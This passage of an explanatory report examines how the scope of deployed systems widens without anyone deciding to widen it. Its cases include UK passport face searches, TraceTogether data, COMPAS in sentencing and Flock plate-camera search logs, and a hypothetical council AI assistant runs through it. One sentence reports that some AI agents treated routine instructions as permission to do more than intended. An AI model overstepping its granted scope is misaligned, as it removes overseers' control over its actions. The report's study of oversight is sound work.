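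By the same formula, 25,000 test miles without an injury crash would show only that such crashes happen less than once every 8,300 miles or so. Deaths are much rarer, and Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than American drivers. The mileage in California's rules can therefore reveal common faults but cannot show that a fleet is safe from rare ones. For rare faults, the safety case needs other evidence, such as simulations of closed lanes.

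The formula also holds only if the uses are independent. The three cars that entered the same closure on Route 101 probably had the same software and encountered the same cones, so their errors are closer to one failure than to three. Successes may not be independent either, so success on 300 nearly identical requests is weaker evidence about a system than success on 300 varied ones.

A large sample can also contain little evidence about a particular task. Suppose auditors find no errors in 10,000 of the council assistant's replies, of which 9,900 confirm that a form has arrived and 100 tell claimants how much overpaid benefit they owe. The upper bound on the error rate is 0.03 per cent for all the replies together, but 3 per cent for the replies about repayment, because the auditors checked only 100 of them. The audit provides no bound for tasks the assistant has never done.

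An assistant's good record on confirmations is weak evidence that it can handle repayment letters, because the two tasks can go wrong in different ways. A confirmation repeats a name and a date, while a repayment letter requires the assistant to find the right period, apply the benefit rules and do the arithmetic. The safe response to a problem can also change. A car that encounters a problem on a quiet street can usually stop and wait, but stopping in a freeway lane may cause a crash. Some evidence still applies, such as tests showing that a car's sensors work in fog. The company should say which evidence carries over and why.

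### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a way to control the software changes that California's list leaves out. Companies that make AI for reading medical scans want to retrain it as they collect more data, but they normally need new authorisation for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. In 2022 Congress let the FDA authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan describes without applying again, provided it follows the plan.

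In its December 2024 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers for three things. First, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make. Second, it writes a protocol for each change, covering the data, retraining, tests, criteria for passing and release of the update. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including their combined effect, so that small changes don't accumulate without anyone assessing the total.

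Suppose a program flags possible bleeding on brain scans so that radiologists look at urgent cases first. Its plan might let the manufacturer release a version retrained for another brand of scanner only if that version catches at least 95 per cent of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans. The manufacturer needs a new authorisation if it wants the program to diagnose bleeding without a radiologist, because that changes the device's intended use. It generally also needs one to rewrite the plan or to make a significant change that the plan doesn't include.

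Because the manufacturer sets the pass mark before it sees the results, it cannot quietly lower the standard after a disappointing test. But the plan controls only what the manufacturer does. If a hospital's radiologists start leaving unflagged scans until the next day, a missed bleed becomes more dangerous, even though the software is unchanged and the manufacturer has followed its plan.

### What a decided expansion leaves behind

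An organisation can also set up stages for itself. OpenAI announced in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it reviews a model before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. Each step brings in more users. Unlike the DMV, OpenAI is judging its own product and has a commercial interest in approving it. Its reviews also concern the model, so a customer still has to decide what its own deployment should cover.

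In all these cases, an identifiable person decides to expand, the next step has limits, the evidence comes before the decision, and the expansion can be stopped or reversed. A monitor can look for traces of each in an organisation's files. Suppose the head of benefits wants the council's assistant to confirm that forms have arrived without an officer reading the confirmations before they are sent.

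| Trace | What the council's file should contain | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Named decision-maker | Written approval from the head of benefits, dated before the first unread confirmation | An approval dated after the change appears in the log |
| Defined next step | Confirmations only, until the scope comes up for renewal in March | Permission to send "routine correspondence" |
| Evidence gathered beforehand | An audit of 300 draft confirmations, with a pass mark set in advance | A year of good replies to other enquiries |
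| A way back | An error count at which officers start reading confirmations again, and someone able to switch off automatic sending | No officers left with time to read them |

The dates matter because an organisation can approve an expansion after it has begun. If the log shows unread confirmations going out on 3 November and the head of benefits signed the approval on 20 November, the growth began as drift. The approval may still be sensible, but the head of benefits was under pressure to approve what staff were already doing.

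The council can lose the ability to reverse the change over time. If it reassigns the officers who used to read replies, it can still switch off automatic sending, but the confirmations will pile up. It should test the reversal once while the change is still small.

### The cost of waiting

Approvals can delay useful technology. Steven Greenhut calls California "notorious for its slow-moving and bureaucratic permitting processes" in R Street Institute's *Robotaxis Make Headway in California*. If Waymo's crash figures are right, keeping its taxis off ordinary streets leads to some injuries that could have been avoided. Supporters of the 2026 expansion included Mothers Against Drunk Driving and several organisations for blind people, many of whom cannot drive.

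For Waymo's latest expansion, the CPUC's approval came 266 days after the DMV's. Waymo spent the first 68 days preparing its request. CPUC staff then took 93 days to ask for more information, which Waymo supplied in 14, and another 91 to finish the review, so the agency accounted for about six months of the total. It was checking Waymo's passenger safety plan and mentioned no new road tests in its letter. The delay to passengers was probably shorter, since CBS News had quoted Waymo as planning to open in San Diego in mid-2026.

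A new concern did emerge during the review. San Francisco had a power outage in December 2025, a month after the DMV's approval, and San Diego's transit system cited it as an example of how Waymo's cars could block streets. In May the CPUC asked Waymo how it would protect passengers during major disruptions. That question might not have come up under a faster approval, though staff could have asked it in January.

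Regulators can save time by asking for less paperwork where they already have the evidence. The full California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) voted on Waymo's first paid driverless service, but staff can approve later expansions. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a CPUC commissioner's proposal, would also confirm that experienced companies don't have to repeat a 30-day attestation of road experience whenever their operating conditions change. Los Angeles's transport department had wanted companies to repeat it for some changes, such as adding freeways. Waymo argued that the requirement made sense only for newcomers, and Baker agreed.

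The freeway ban two months later supports the city's distinction between types of change, because driving on ordinary streets had not prepared the cars for freeway construction zones. Another 30 days might not have helped, since Waymo had already carried passengers on freeways for months. Tests in simulated and staged work zones would have addressed the risk more directly and perhaps faster.

The council can likewise match the checks to the harm an error could do and how easily staff could correct it. A week-long audit may be enough for confirmations, while repayment letters need a longer trial in which officers still read every letter. If a harmless change takes nine months to approve, officers will probably make it without asking.

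## How does scope widen when nobody decides to widen it?

Officers who skip a slow approval know they are changing something, but scope can also widen through ordinary work, such as answering another department's request, using an old legal power, installing an update or reading a report. The best-documented cases come from government databases and scoring tools that are older than today's chatbots.

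### When the next use is cheap

An organisation does most of the expensive work for a system's first use, when it collects and organises the data and trains staff. A second use may require little more than an email. Kornweitz gives the example of a workplace entry system, which an employer can reuse to record attendance or check that staff are wearing masks.

This is how British passport photographs also came to be used to identify police suspects. The Home Office's staff guidance, *Handling facial image search requests from law enforcement organisations*, gives the purpose of the photograph collection as keeping the passport system and the border secure, plus anything "ancillary" to issuing and cancelling passports. The photographs follow an international standard, and the Passport Office employs counter-fraud officers trained to search them. So a police force with a picture of an unknown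 suspect, perhaps from a security camera, can email a request, and Passport Office staff search the whole collection with facial-recognition software.

Police use of facial recognition to search the passport database became public in 2024. Wilding and Hymas reported in *Police secretly conducting facial recognition searches of passport database* that the searches dated from at least 2019 and that forces had made 391 in five years, most of them in 2023. *Revealed*, by the campaign group Privacy International, later gave these counts, which also cover the database of visa and immigration photographs.

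| Period | Searches of passport photographs | Searches of immigration photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | No figure published |
| 2023 | 417 | 16 |
| 2024 | 377 (January to October) | 102 |
| January to mid-May 2025 | No figure published | 34 |

The 2023 figure is higher than the reporters' five-year total, probably because their data stopped in September 2023. Privacy International wrote that passport searches had "skyrocketed", which is true up to 2023. After that, the searches rose only slightly, from about 35 a month to 38.

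These counts measure volume, but the scope changed with the first police search, because a photograph supplied for travel could then identify its owner as a suspect. The earliest record of that change was the first police request in the Passport Office's files, which a rule to flag any search requested from outside the office would have caught. A chart of all police face searches would have hidden the change even in 2023, since forces now run more than 25,000 searches a month on their own database of people they have arrested.

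The Home Secretary could have set a policy before that first search, or Parliament could have passed a law. The Home Office's *Facial image search requests* (2025) shows that the ministry first published its guidance on 15 September 2025, about six years after the earliest known searches and a few weeks after campaigners threatened legal action. The guidance requires a serious purpose, approval from someone of roughly inspector rank, and two Home Office staff to confirm any match.

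The Home Office says the searches are lawful and rare. It relies on common law and the royal prerogative, the powers ministers hold without an Act of Parliament. In *Passports*, Jones (2026), as policing minister, told Parliament that the searches were for serious cases, such as sexual and violent offences, and that live facial-recognition cameras did not use the photographs. Campaigners reply that the searches have no clear legal basis and that the government kept them from Parliament. In October 2023 an earlier policing minister, Chris Philp, talked of searching passport photographs "for crime generally", although the Home Office has since denied doing so.

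A published limit still leaves room for growth. The guidance counts an offence as serious if it could normally bring two years in prison and involves, for example, "online criminality" or a large financial gain. In August the Home Office (2026) issued separate guidance for its own border and immigration teams. One passage limits searches to serious crime, national security and the protection of life, but another allows searches to find out whether someone has sought "anything to which the person is not legally entitled". A caseworker could justify far more searches with the second passage than with the first. The longer list of purposes does not prove further growth, though, because these internal searches may be as old as the police ones.

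Public debate about the practice is now under way. In *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office asked when police should be able to search other government databases, including passports, by face. It listed the fact that data "was acquired for another purpose" as one factor to weigh. In *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), it promises a law and an independent oversight body. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner welcomes the plan in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) but asks how the law will measure necessity and proportionality. The bill had not reached Parliament by mid-November.

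### When an old power reaches new data

Singapore introduced TraceTogether in 2020 to find people who had been near someone with COVID-19. A phone app or a small token recorded which other devices were nearby, kept the encrypted record for 25 days and did not track location. In a speech published by Singapore's main opposition party, the Workers' Party (2021), an MP recalled that from at least mid-2020 several ministers had given blanket assurances that the government would use the data only for contact tracing.

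On 4 January 2021, another MP asked about the use of TraceTogether data in criminal investigations. Tan (2021), in *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used*, replied for the government that the Criminal Procedure Code allowed the police to obtain "any data", including this data. Asia Law Network's *Why is everyone suddenly buzzing about TraceTogether?* quotes section 20 of the Code, which covers data that an officer considers "necessary or desirable" for an investigation. The programme updated its privacy statement the same day as the reply.

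The next day the minister in charge, Balakrishnan, who had been one of those giving assurances, told Parliament, "Frankly, I had not thought of the CPC when I spoke earlier" (*Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021). According to a press report reposted by the blog If Only Singaporeans (2021), he also disclosed that the police had used the data once, in a murder investigation.

Neither the app nor the law had changed. The police had been able to demand the data since the programme began, much as an AI assistant can hold a permission that nobody has used yet. TraceTogether's own records might never have shown that the police were using the data, because officers obtained it by ordering someone to hand over a phone or token. The first record of that use would have been the order in a police file. A lawyer could have found the problem before anyone downloaded the app by listing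 everyone with a legal power to demand the data and comparing the list with the promise.

Parliament could have restricted that power at launch, or ministers could have mentioned it when they gave their assurances. The Workers' Party MP asked why nobody in the government had corrected them in all those months.

Balakrishnan defended police access by comparing the data with phone and banking records, which the police can also obtain. He argued that it would be unreasonable to put any class of data out of reach in a murder or terrorism case. His argument is serious, and a single search in a murder case is hardly mass surveillance. But the comparison leaves out ministers' promise that the data had only one use. By then 78 per cent of residents were taking part in the programme, and some had presumably joined because of that promise.

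Three days later the government admitted an error, which MDDI's *Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions* (2021), a statement on the website of Singapore's digital ministry, describes as "not stating" that the Code applied. So the government was apologising for not disclosing the power rather than for having it. MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021) announced an urgent bill on 1 February to restrict police use of the data to serious offences. The following day, as TODAY's *TraceTogether data use* (2021) reports, Balakrishnan took full responsibility for the mistake but said it would be "unconscionable" to inhibit police work.

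### When people compare each step with the last one

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in a study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in a booster rocket had failed in cold weather. Hot gas was not supposed to damage these seals, but engineers had found damage as early as the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and kept flying. When later flights came back with more damage, the engineers compared it with the damage they had already accepted. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold, but their managers overruled them.

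In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan found that people at NASA had mostly followed the rules. They held the required reviews and wrote down their reasons. But over several years, they had come to treat as normal something the original design ruled out.

Each safe return also seemed to confirm the previous judgement. The shuttle had completed 24 missions before *Challenger*'s last flight. Even if all 24 had been equally risky, that record could only have shown, with 95 per cent confidence, that the risk of disaster was below about one in eight per flight.

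A monitoring system can make the same mistake automatically. Suppose 2 per cent of requests to the council's housing-benefit assistant fall outside the approved tasks when monitoring begins, and the share rises by three percentage points every quarter. The council has set an alarm for any rise of more than five percentage points.

| Quarter | Share outside approved tasks | Rise since last quarter | Rise since the start |
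|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | – | – |
| First | 5% | 3 points | 3 points |
| Second | 8% | 3 points | 6 points |
| Third | 11% | 3 points | 9 points |
| Fourth | 14% | 3 points | 12 points |

If the alarm compares each quarter with the one before, it never goes off, even though the share has grown sevenfold in a year. It would go off in the second quarter if it compared each quarter with the start. Many dashboards show change since the previous period by default. This helps a manager who wants to know what is new, but it hides slow growth.

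### When the provider changes the product

A deployment's scope can also widen because the provider changes the product. Microsoft's Copilot Chat gained web search at the US Department of Veterans Affairs after inspectors had reviewed the tool, and Anthropic made automatic approval the default for many users of Claude Code. Both were product decisions that did not depend on what any particular deployer had approved.

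The new Claude Code default did not override existing choices, so a scope statement protects a deployment better when an administrator has also implemented it in the settings.

Suppose the council's supplier adds a "suggested next step" below every case summary. Officers would still request only a summary, but some of the suggestions would amount to recommendations about payments, which the council has excluded from the system's scope. The change would first be recorded in the supplier's release notes, so someone at the council should compare these with the scope statement before an update goes live. The contract could also require new features to be switched off by default.

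A system can even widen its own scope without an update. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than people had intended.

### When an output gains weight

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) scores an offender's risk of pretrial misconduct, general reoffending and violent reoffending, each from one to ten. According to the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the company Northpointe designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's corrections department chose it for statewide use in 2012.

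Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge then ordered a background report, which came with Loomis's three COMPAS scores, all high. The report warned that the scores were not meant for deciding how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender went to prison.

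The prosecutor nonetheless presented the scores as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision, when he ruled out probation. He sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in confinement and five under supervision.

A judge was reading the COMPAS score, but it was the same kind of score the tool would produce for a treatment plan, so the tool's log would have recorded a routine assessment. The earliest sign of the wider use would have been the first background report sent to a judge with a score attached. A monitor therefore needs to know who receives a system's outputs as well as who uses the system.

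Loomis's expert witness, David Thompson, testified that COMPAS was not designed for decisions about imprisonment. It compares a person with a group of people who have similar histories, so it does not predict what that individual will do. Wisconsin had not yet finished validating it statistically on its own population. A New York study found the general reoffending scale satisfactory, but in California a 2007 review found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending by the state's inmates. A 2010 study there found that the general scale met the usual standard but the violence scale did not.

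The Supreme Court upheld the sentence in July 2016. It allowed judges to consider the scores, but not as the deciding factor in whether someone could live safely in the community. It also required future reports to carry warnings, including that some studies suggested the scores might disproportionately classify minority offenders as high risk. The main argument for using the scores was that judges would otherwise rely more on intuition, which is also fallible and nobody validates.

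The court's limit is hard to enforce. The judge in Loomis's case gave other reasons and later said he would have passed the same sentence without the scores. That may well be true, but a judge can list reasons without knowing how much each one influenced the decision, and a transcript shows only which reasons were listed.

Wisconsin's legislature could have decided the matter openly before then, as Kentucky's had by passing a law telling judges to consider risk assessments at sentencing. The corrections department could also have kept the scores out of reports for judges. Northpointe had little reason to object to a wider market. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, a statement from equivant, which now sells COMPAS, presents the ruling as affirming the tool's use in sentencing.

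Ordinary records can become more consequential in the same way. In *Criminal Data Function Creep*, Lageson (2026) examined the criminal records of 104 people in New Jersey. Public agencies create such records to process cases, and companies turn them into background reports and risk scores that can affect whether someone gets a job or an apartment. Lageson found incorrect and misleading entries and information that people could not trace. Many people in the study gave up trying to correct their records.

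### Did nobody really decide?

People made decisions in all these cases, but each decision was about one suspect, one report or one flight. Police officers asked for each passport search and Passport Office staff agreed to run it. Somebody at Wisconsin's corrections department arranged for COMPAS scores to go into reports for judges. NASA formally reviewed the shuttle's readiness before every launch. Approving a search for a murder suspect is different from making the nation's passport photographs available to the police, which an inspector has no authority to do.

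TraceTogether's scope widened through two conflicting decisions rather than a series of small steps. Legislators had given the police a broad power, ministers had made a narrow promise, and both had the authority to do so. Nobody responsible for both the power and the promise compared them until an MP asked.

Saying that a practice has "grown up over time" can also be an excuse, because it lets an organisation avoid naming the person who allowed it. After the passport searches came to light, the Conservative MP David Davis said that the House of Commons should learn "precisely who authorised this", as Wilding and Hymas report. If a senior official had knowingly approved police access to the whole collection in 2019, the case would be a secret decision rather than drift. The search counts are consistent with either explanation, so a monitor would have to look for the first agreement between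 the police and the Passport Office and find out who signed it.

In all three precedents, someone with wider authority eventually allowed the new use to continue with limits. Singapore's government kept police access for serious offences, Wisconsin's court allowed the scores at sentencing with warnings, and the Home Office kept the searches for cases above a threshold of seriousness. By then, people relied on the practice and could point to crimes it might help solve or sentences it had informed. Three famous cases can't show how often this happens, because uses that an organisation quietly stops rarely become famous. But they suggest that an early warning is more useful than a thorough inquiry several years later.

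In the July log entry, a fraud investigator used the council's assistant to summarise a file and a council-tax account. This could have come about through equally ordinary decisions. An IT administrator gave the fraud team accounts because its manager asked. A technician connected the council-tax records to save officers from looking them up. Officer 31 stopped opening case files because the summaries seemed good. Only the head of benefits had the authority to widen the assistant's scope, and each of these people could honestly say that they had not done so. If someone compared the accounts, data connections and officers' use of case files with the original scope statement every quarter, the head of benefits would see all three changes together and could approve, test or reverse them.

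## What did the search logs of a licence-plate camera network reveal?

The head of benefits will learn about those three changes only if someone reads the log. In the United States, thousands of police agencies share a network of AI licence-plate cameras that logs every search. Journalists and campaigners obtained many of these logs through public-records requests and found that officers were using the cameras for much more than investigating stolen cars and violent crime.

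Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, runs the network and put up its first camera in 2017, after a string of thefts in its founder's neighbourhood. By August 2026 the network had more than 120,000 cameras and about 140,000 active users, according to a *Washington Post* investigation that *The Philadelphia Inquirer* republished as *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026).

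### One search, thousands of logs

A town leases the cameras and mounts them beside its roads. Image-recognition software reads each passing car's plate and records the car's make, colour and other features, along with the time and place. The town's police can search these records by plate or by description. They can also let other agencies search the records, in the same state or nationwide, and most departments do. Officers don't need a warrant, and until December 2025 the system only prompted them to type a reason for the search.

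Colwell (2025) explained in an email to Flock's police customers, *What you Need to Know About Recent Online Disclosures*, that each agency has two logs. The organisation audit log lists searches by the agency's own staff. The network audit log lists every search of the agency's cameras, including those by officers elsewhere. If an officer searches the cameras of 5,000 agencies, the search appears in 5,000 network logs. A single town's log can therefore show searches by police across the country, but anyone combining several towns' logs has to remove duplicates before counting searches.

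### What officers typed

In 2025, anonymous researchers obtained the search log of the police department in Danville, Illinois, and gave it to reporters at 404 Media. The reporters read the reasons officers had typed for the lookups and asked police departments to explain them. *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reports more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police made at the federal government's request or as an informal favour to it, or that had a potential immigration focus. The typed reasons included "immigration" and "ICE" (Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that carries out deportations).

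Flock had no formal contract with ICE, so its customer list would not have revealed this use. The log also shows roughly when the change happened. Officers had mentioned ICE under both President Biden and President Trump, but every lookup with "immigration" as its stated reason came after Trump took office in January 2025. Some federal agents had also used the system directly. In *Ensuring Local Compliance*, Flock's chief executive, Langley (2025), acknowledged limited pilots with the border agency and with Homeland Security Investigations, an arm of ICE, and said some of the company's earlier statements had been inaccurate.

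The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, assembled a much larger collection of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. It looked for particular words in the reasons logged for the searches, and later published similar analyses of other uses and periods.

| Use the EFF looked for | Period | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Protests | December 2024 to October 2025 | Hundreds of searches by more than 50 agencies |
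| Slurs and other terms for Romani people | June 2024 to October 2025 | Hundreds of searches by more than 80 agencies |
| Checks on where pupils live, by school police in Buford, Georgia | January 2025 to March 2026 | More than 375 searches, over half of all those the school police ran |

Searching the logs for particular words can produce false positives. The EFF dropped one agency from its list of those that had used slurs because the word was someone's name. Some of the protest-related searches were meant to protect protesters, including 22 in Wichita, Kansas, that followed a tip about someone planning to harm them. In Davidson, North Carolina, an officer gave "Employment Background" as the reason for a search, but the police chief told the EFF that it concerned a possible breach of a protective order, discovered during a background check.

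Undercounting is probably the bigger problem. About 20 per cent of the searches in the EFF's large collection, some 2.4 million, gave a vague reason such as "investigation" and could have been for almost anything. In Norfolk, Virginia, nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years gave the reason as "cj", "stolen" or "inv". *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports that one officer there repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing. The database comes from the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing the city over its cameras.

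The typed reasons are therefore good evidence that a use occurred, but they don't reliably show how common it was. Even a clear reason can leave the purpose of a search in dispute. A Texas sheriff's office searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman suspected of ending her own pregnancy, and mentioned the abortion in the log. Flock says that her family had reported her missing and that the search was for her safety. The EFF replies that the officer still used her suspected abortion as a reason to track her.

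### Crime-solving, drift or misuse?

Police departments agree in their contracts with Flock to use the system only for "bona fide investigations" of crime. This gives them a written baseline, though a broad one. Searching for a stolen car or a suspected gunman clearly fits it, and cities thought they were buying the system for searches like these.

The school checks in Buford are harder to classify. The district defends them as a way to stop families from lying about their address to get into a sought-after school, so the people in charge appear to have accepted the use. But officers ran some of these searches across more than 5,800 camera networks, and nothing suggests that the other agencies had considered whether their cameras should help a Georgia school district check addresses. A search can therefore be a deliberate expansion for the agency that runs it and still be drift for the agencies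 whose cameras it uses.

Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, ran 35 school-related searches in three months. They pointed out that a false statement of residency may be a felony, in which case the searches could count as criminal investigations. The department did not tell the EFF how many of its suspicions were justified, a figure needed to judge whether the cameras work well for this purpose. Searches on job applicants are a clearer case. Several agencies gave reasons such as "pre employment background", and if those searches were what they seem to be, they broke the contract even if a police chief had approved them.

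The log alone cannot show whether a search that used a slur was misuse. In Palos Heights, Illinois, police said their two dozen searches were all part of one investigation into fraudulent contracting, but acknowledged the language was inappropriate. Police in Grand Prairie, Texas, typed a slur but named no crime when they ran six searches with a feature that finds vehicles travelling together. That looks more like targeting an ethnic group, which many agencies' policies forbid. The searches ran through thousands of other departments' systems, and the EFF found no sign that any of those departments had objected.

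How to classify an immigration lookup depends on the law where the cameras are. According to the EFF, California law bars police from sharing plate data with federal or out-of-state agencies, so a lookup that got around the ban would be misuse. In a state without such a law, a lookup done as an informal favour to a federal agent is drift unless someone with authority over the cameras agreed to it.

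### Officers who tracked their partners

The *Post*'s reporters examined police and court records and found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of using plate readers for unauthorised purposes. Flock's system was involved in 46 of the cases, and competitors' systems in the rest. In 26 of the 50, investigators or prosecutors said the officers had spied on wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners or women they wanted to meet.

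The typed reason is little help here, because an officer who is stalking someone has good reason to lie. According to a criminal complaint, an officer in Wisconsin labelled his searches for a woman's car "welfare" checks. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in office.

Search logs show that the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, looked up the plates of his former girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m. State investigators arrested him in November 2025, and he died before trial.

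His former girlfriend learned the scale of the searches from Have I Been Flocked, a website that collects released logs and lets people look up their own plates. In Milwaukee, an officer allegedly tracked his partner and one of the partner's exes nearly 180 times in two months. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* notes that this case, too, came to light because the people he was tracking checked the website.

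Flock launched its own detection software, Audit Assistance, in April 2026. It alerts a supervisor to suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one vehicle or searches by off-duty officers. In August the police department in Savannah, Georgia, fired six employees after the software flagged their searches. *Flock Safety says it will totally be better* (Rankin and Lauer, 2026) reports that the six were accused of looking up friends and family and of letting an officer from another agency use the cameras. *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) quotes Savannah's mayor, who wrote that "the safeguards worked."

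The software is probably much less effective against drift. Augusta CEO's *Flock Safety Introduces Audit Assistance* (2026) describes it as finding patterns "outside an agency's typical usage", which helps find one officer who behaves differently from the rest. But in Buford, three-quarters of the searches in the first three months of 2026 were school-residency checks, so those checks were typical usage. To catch drift, the software would have to compare searches with the contract's wording instead of the agency's typical usage.

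Nobody knows what share of misuse such audits find, either. Abusaid (2026) reports in *Flock audit finds dozens of questionable searches by Atlanta police officers* that Atlanta's police audited 115,578 searches and flagged about 79, or 0.07 per cent, for further review. If all 79 were improper and the audit caught 95 per cent of improper searches, there were about 83 in total, but if it caught 5 per cent, there were nearly 1,600. The ACLU (2026), a civil-liberties group, makes the same objection to Flock's software and wants it independently evaluated.

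### How the logs changed once people read them

Several police departments responded to the EFF by changing how they record the reasons for searches. Sacramento police reminded staff to be careful about how they document reasons, and a police representative in Irvine, California, suggested using a case number or "a different term". If slurs disappear from next year's logs, officers may have stopped singling out Romani people, or they may be running the same searches under another description.

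Flock also changed the form in December 2025. Officers must now choose at least one type of offence from a menu, and the typed reason is optional unless the agency requires it or the officer chooses "Other". *Offense Type Dropdown* (Thomas, 2025) presents this as a way to make records more consistent. This helps auditors, who can count standard categories more easily than thousands of abbreviations.

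But logs made with the menu can't be compared with earlier ones. Suppose an officer in Buford used to type "RV", for residency verification, and now picks "fraud". The share of searches logged as residency checks would fall from over half to zero, even though the officer was doing the same thing as before. Officers can also see from a menu which answers the system will accept. The ACLU says that even before the menu, officers typed "investigation" or "hehehe" to get past a filter meant to block impermissible searches.

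The other December change affected outsiders more. Colwell announced by email that network logs would no longer include officers' names, the plates they searched for, vehicle descriptions or typed reasons. The logs would still show the searching agency, the date, the type of offence and an identifier for each search. Thomas wrote a day later that any typed reasons would stay in the network logs, so Flock's accounts conflict on that point. Police confirmed, in a reply published in Have I Been Flocked's *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data*, that names, plates and vehicle descriptions disappeared on 11 December.

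Flock said that it was protecting officers and active investigations. The concern is reasonable, since suspects who find their plates on a public website learn that the police are looking for them. But officers' names and plate numbers also exposed the searches in Braselton and Milwaukee. Those details now remain only in the searching agency's own log. Under that arrangement, anyone investigating the Braselton police chief would have had to ask the chief's own department for the evidence.

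Flock could have replaced each name and plate with a code and left the key with the searching agency. Outsiders could still have seen that one officer had looked up the same car 600 times, without learning the officer's name or the plate number.

### The August 2026 changes

On 13 August 2026, nine days after the *Post*'s investigation appeared in the *Inquirer*, *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) announced another round of changes. Audit Assistance, which just over a third of customers had adopted, would become compulsory for police by the end of the year. The system would lock out users whose searches met its criteria for abnormal behaviour until an administrator reviewed them. Every search would need a case code, except in emergencies, which the system would flag for review. Flock also cut the default period for keeping camera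 data from 30 days to seven.

| Change | Effect on an agency's own auditors | Effect on outside scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Menu of offences (December 2025) | Easier counting, but less detail when officers skip the typed reason | Less detail, and a break with earlier logs |
| No names or plates in network logs (December 2025) | None for their own officers; they can no longer identify outside officers who search their cameras | Much weaker, because nobody can look up a plate in another town's new logs |
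| Compulsory audit software and lockouts (by the end of 2026) | Stronger against unusual individuals | None directly, because alerts go to supervisors |
| Compulsory case codes (by the end of 2026) | Stronger, if someone checks the codes against the case files | Little, unless agencies release the codes and the files |
| Seven-day default for camera data (August 2026) | None; it limits what a search can find | None |

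Case codes are the most promising of these for detecting misuse, because they connect a search to a record outside Flock's system. An auditor can open the case file and check whether it mentions the car. This should expose invented codes, as well as cases where an officer has searched for one plate under several different codes. But a code shows only that a case exists. If Buford's school police open a case for each family they suspect, all their residency checks will have valid codes.

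The Institute for Justice (2026) argues, from its lawsuit in Norfolk, that audits cannot work without enough staff to carry them out.

The shorter retention period also protects people, because an officer who looks up a former partner would see a week of her movements instead of a month. But he could still search again every week, and existing customers keep their current period unless they choose to change it.

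Langley also promised a filter that would let a city block outside searches for particular offences, such as immigration violations. Cleveland had already tried similar filters, but agencies in Texas and Florida ran 163 immigration searches on its cameras in January 2026 while the filters were switched on, according to Landes in *Cleveland Flock Surveillance Network Used for Immigration Searches Despite Safeguards*. The city blamed an error by Flock. Even a working filter depends on officers choosing the true offence from the menu.

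### Solved cases and local control

Flock's main reply to its critics is that sharing is a local decision. Langley writes that its customers own the data and decide who can see it. In 2025 he told *Forbes* that he did not think it was the company's job "to police the police", though by August 2026 he agreed with critics that case numbers should be compulsory.

A town can switch off sharing, and some have, but it needs to know who has access to make that decision properly. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident learned through a records request that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's data, and the city shut down and covered its cameras. Deciding which agencies may search is also separate from deciding what they may search for, which is why the logs surprised people in towns that had agreed to share.

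Supporters point to the crimes the cameras help solve. The Marshall Project (2026) reports that police called Flock a primary tool in locating the suspect in the December 2025 mass shooting at Brown University. Langley says the technology assists in more than a million solved crimes a year, and that in July 2026 it detected over 1,000 missing people and more than 20,000 stolen cars. These are the company's figures, and they don't show how many cases police would have solved anyway. They are still evidence that the cameras are useful for their original purpose, but not that they are useful for checking on pupils or job applicants.

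David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, called the known misuse cases an "infinitesimally small number". The 46 Flock cases in the *Post*'s count equal about 0.03 per cent of the company's active users, but they include only officers who were caught, and many agencies rarely looked for misuse. Ulevitch also made a stronger point, that the officers would have escaped punishment without Flock, since an officer who follows a former partner in his own car leaves no log.

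Critics' more basic objection is that logs can be checked only after a search has happened. In *The Trouble with Flock Cameras is the Surveillance System's Architecture*, Fradella (2026) blames the system's design as well as some of its users. The Institute for Justice and the EFF want police to get a warrant first, which would leave the decision to a judge outside the department. Christian Quinn, a former police commander who advises agencies and technology companies, replies that officers usually need plate information quickly and that a warrant could delay them in an emergency. An emergency exception, like the one in Flock's own rule on case codes, would address part of his objection.

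### After the backlash

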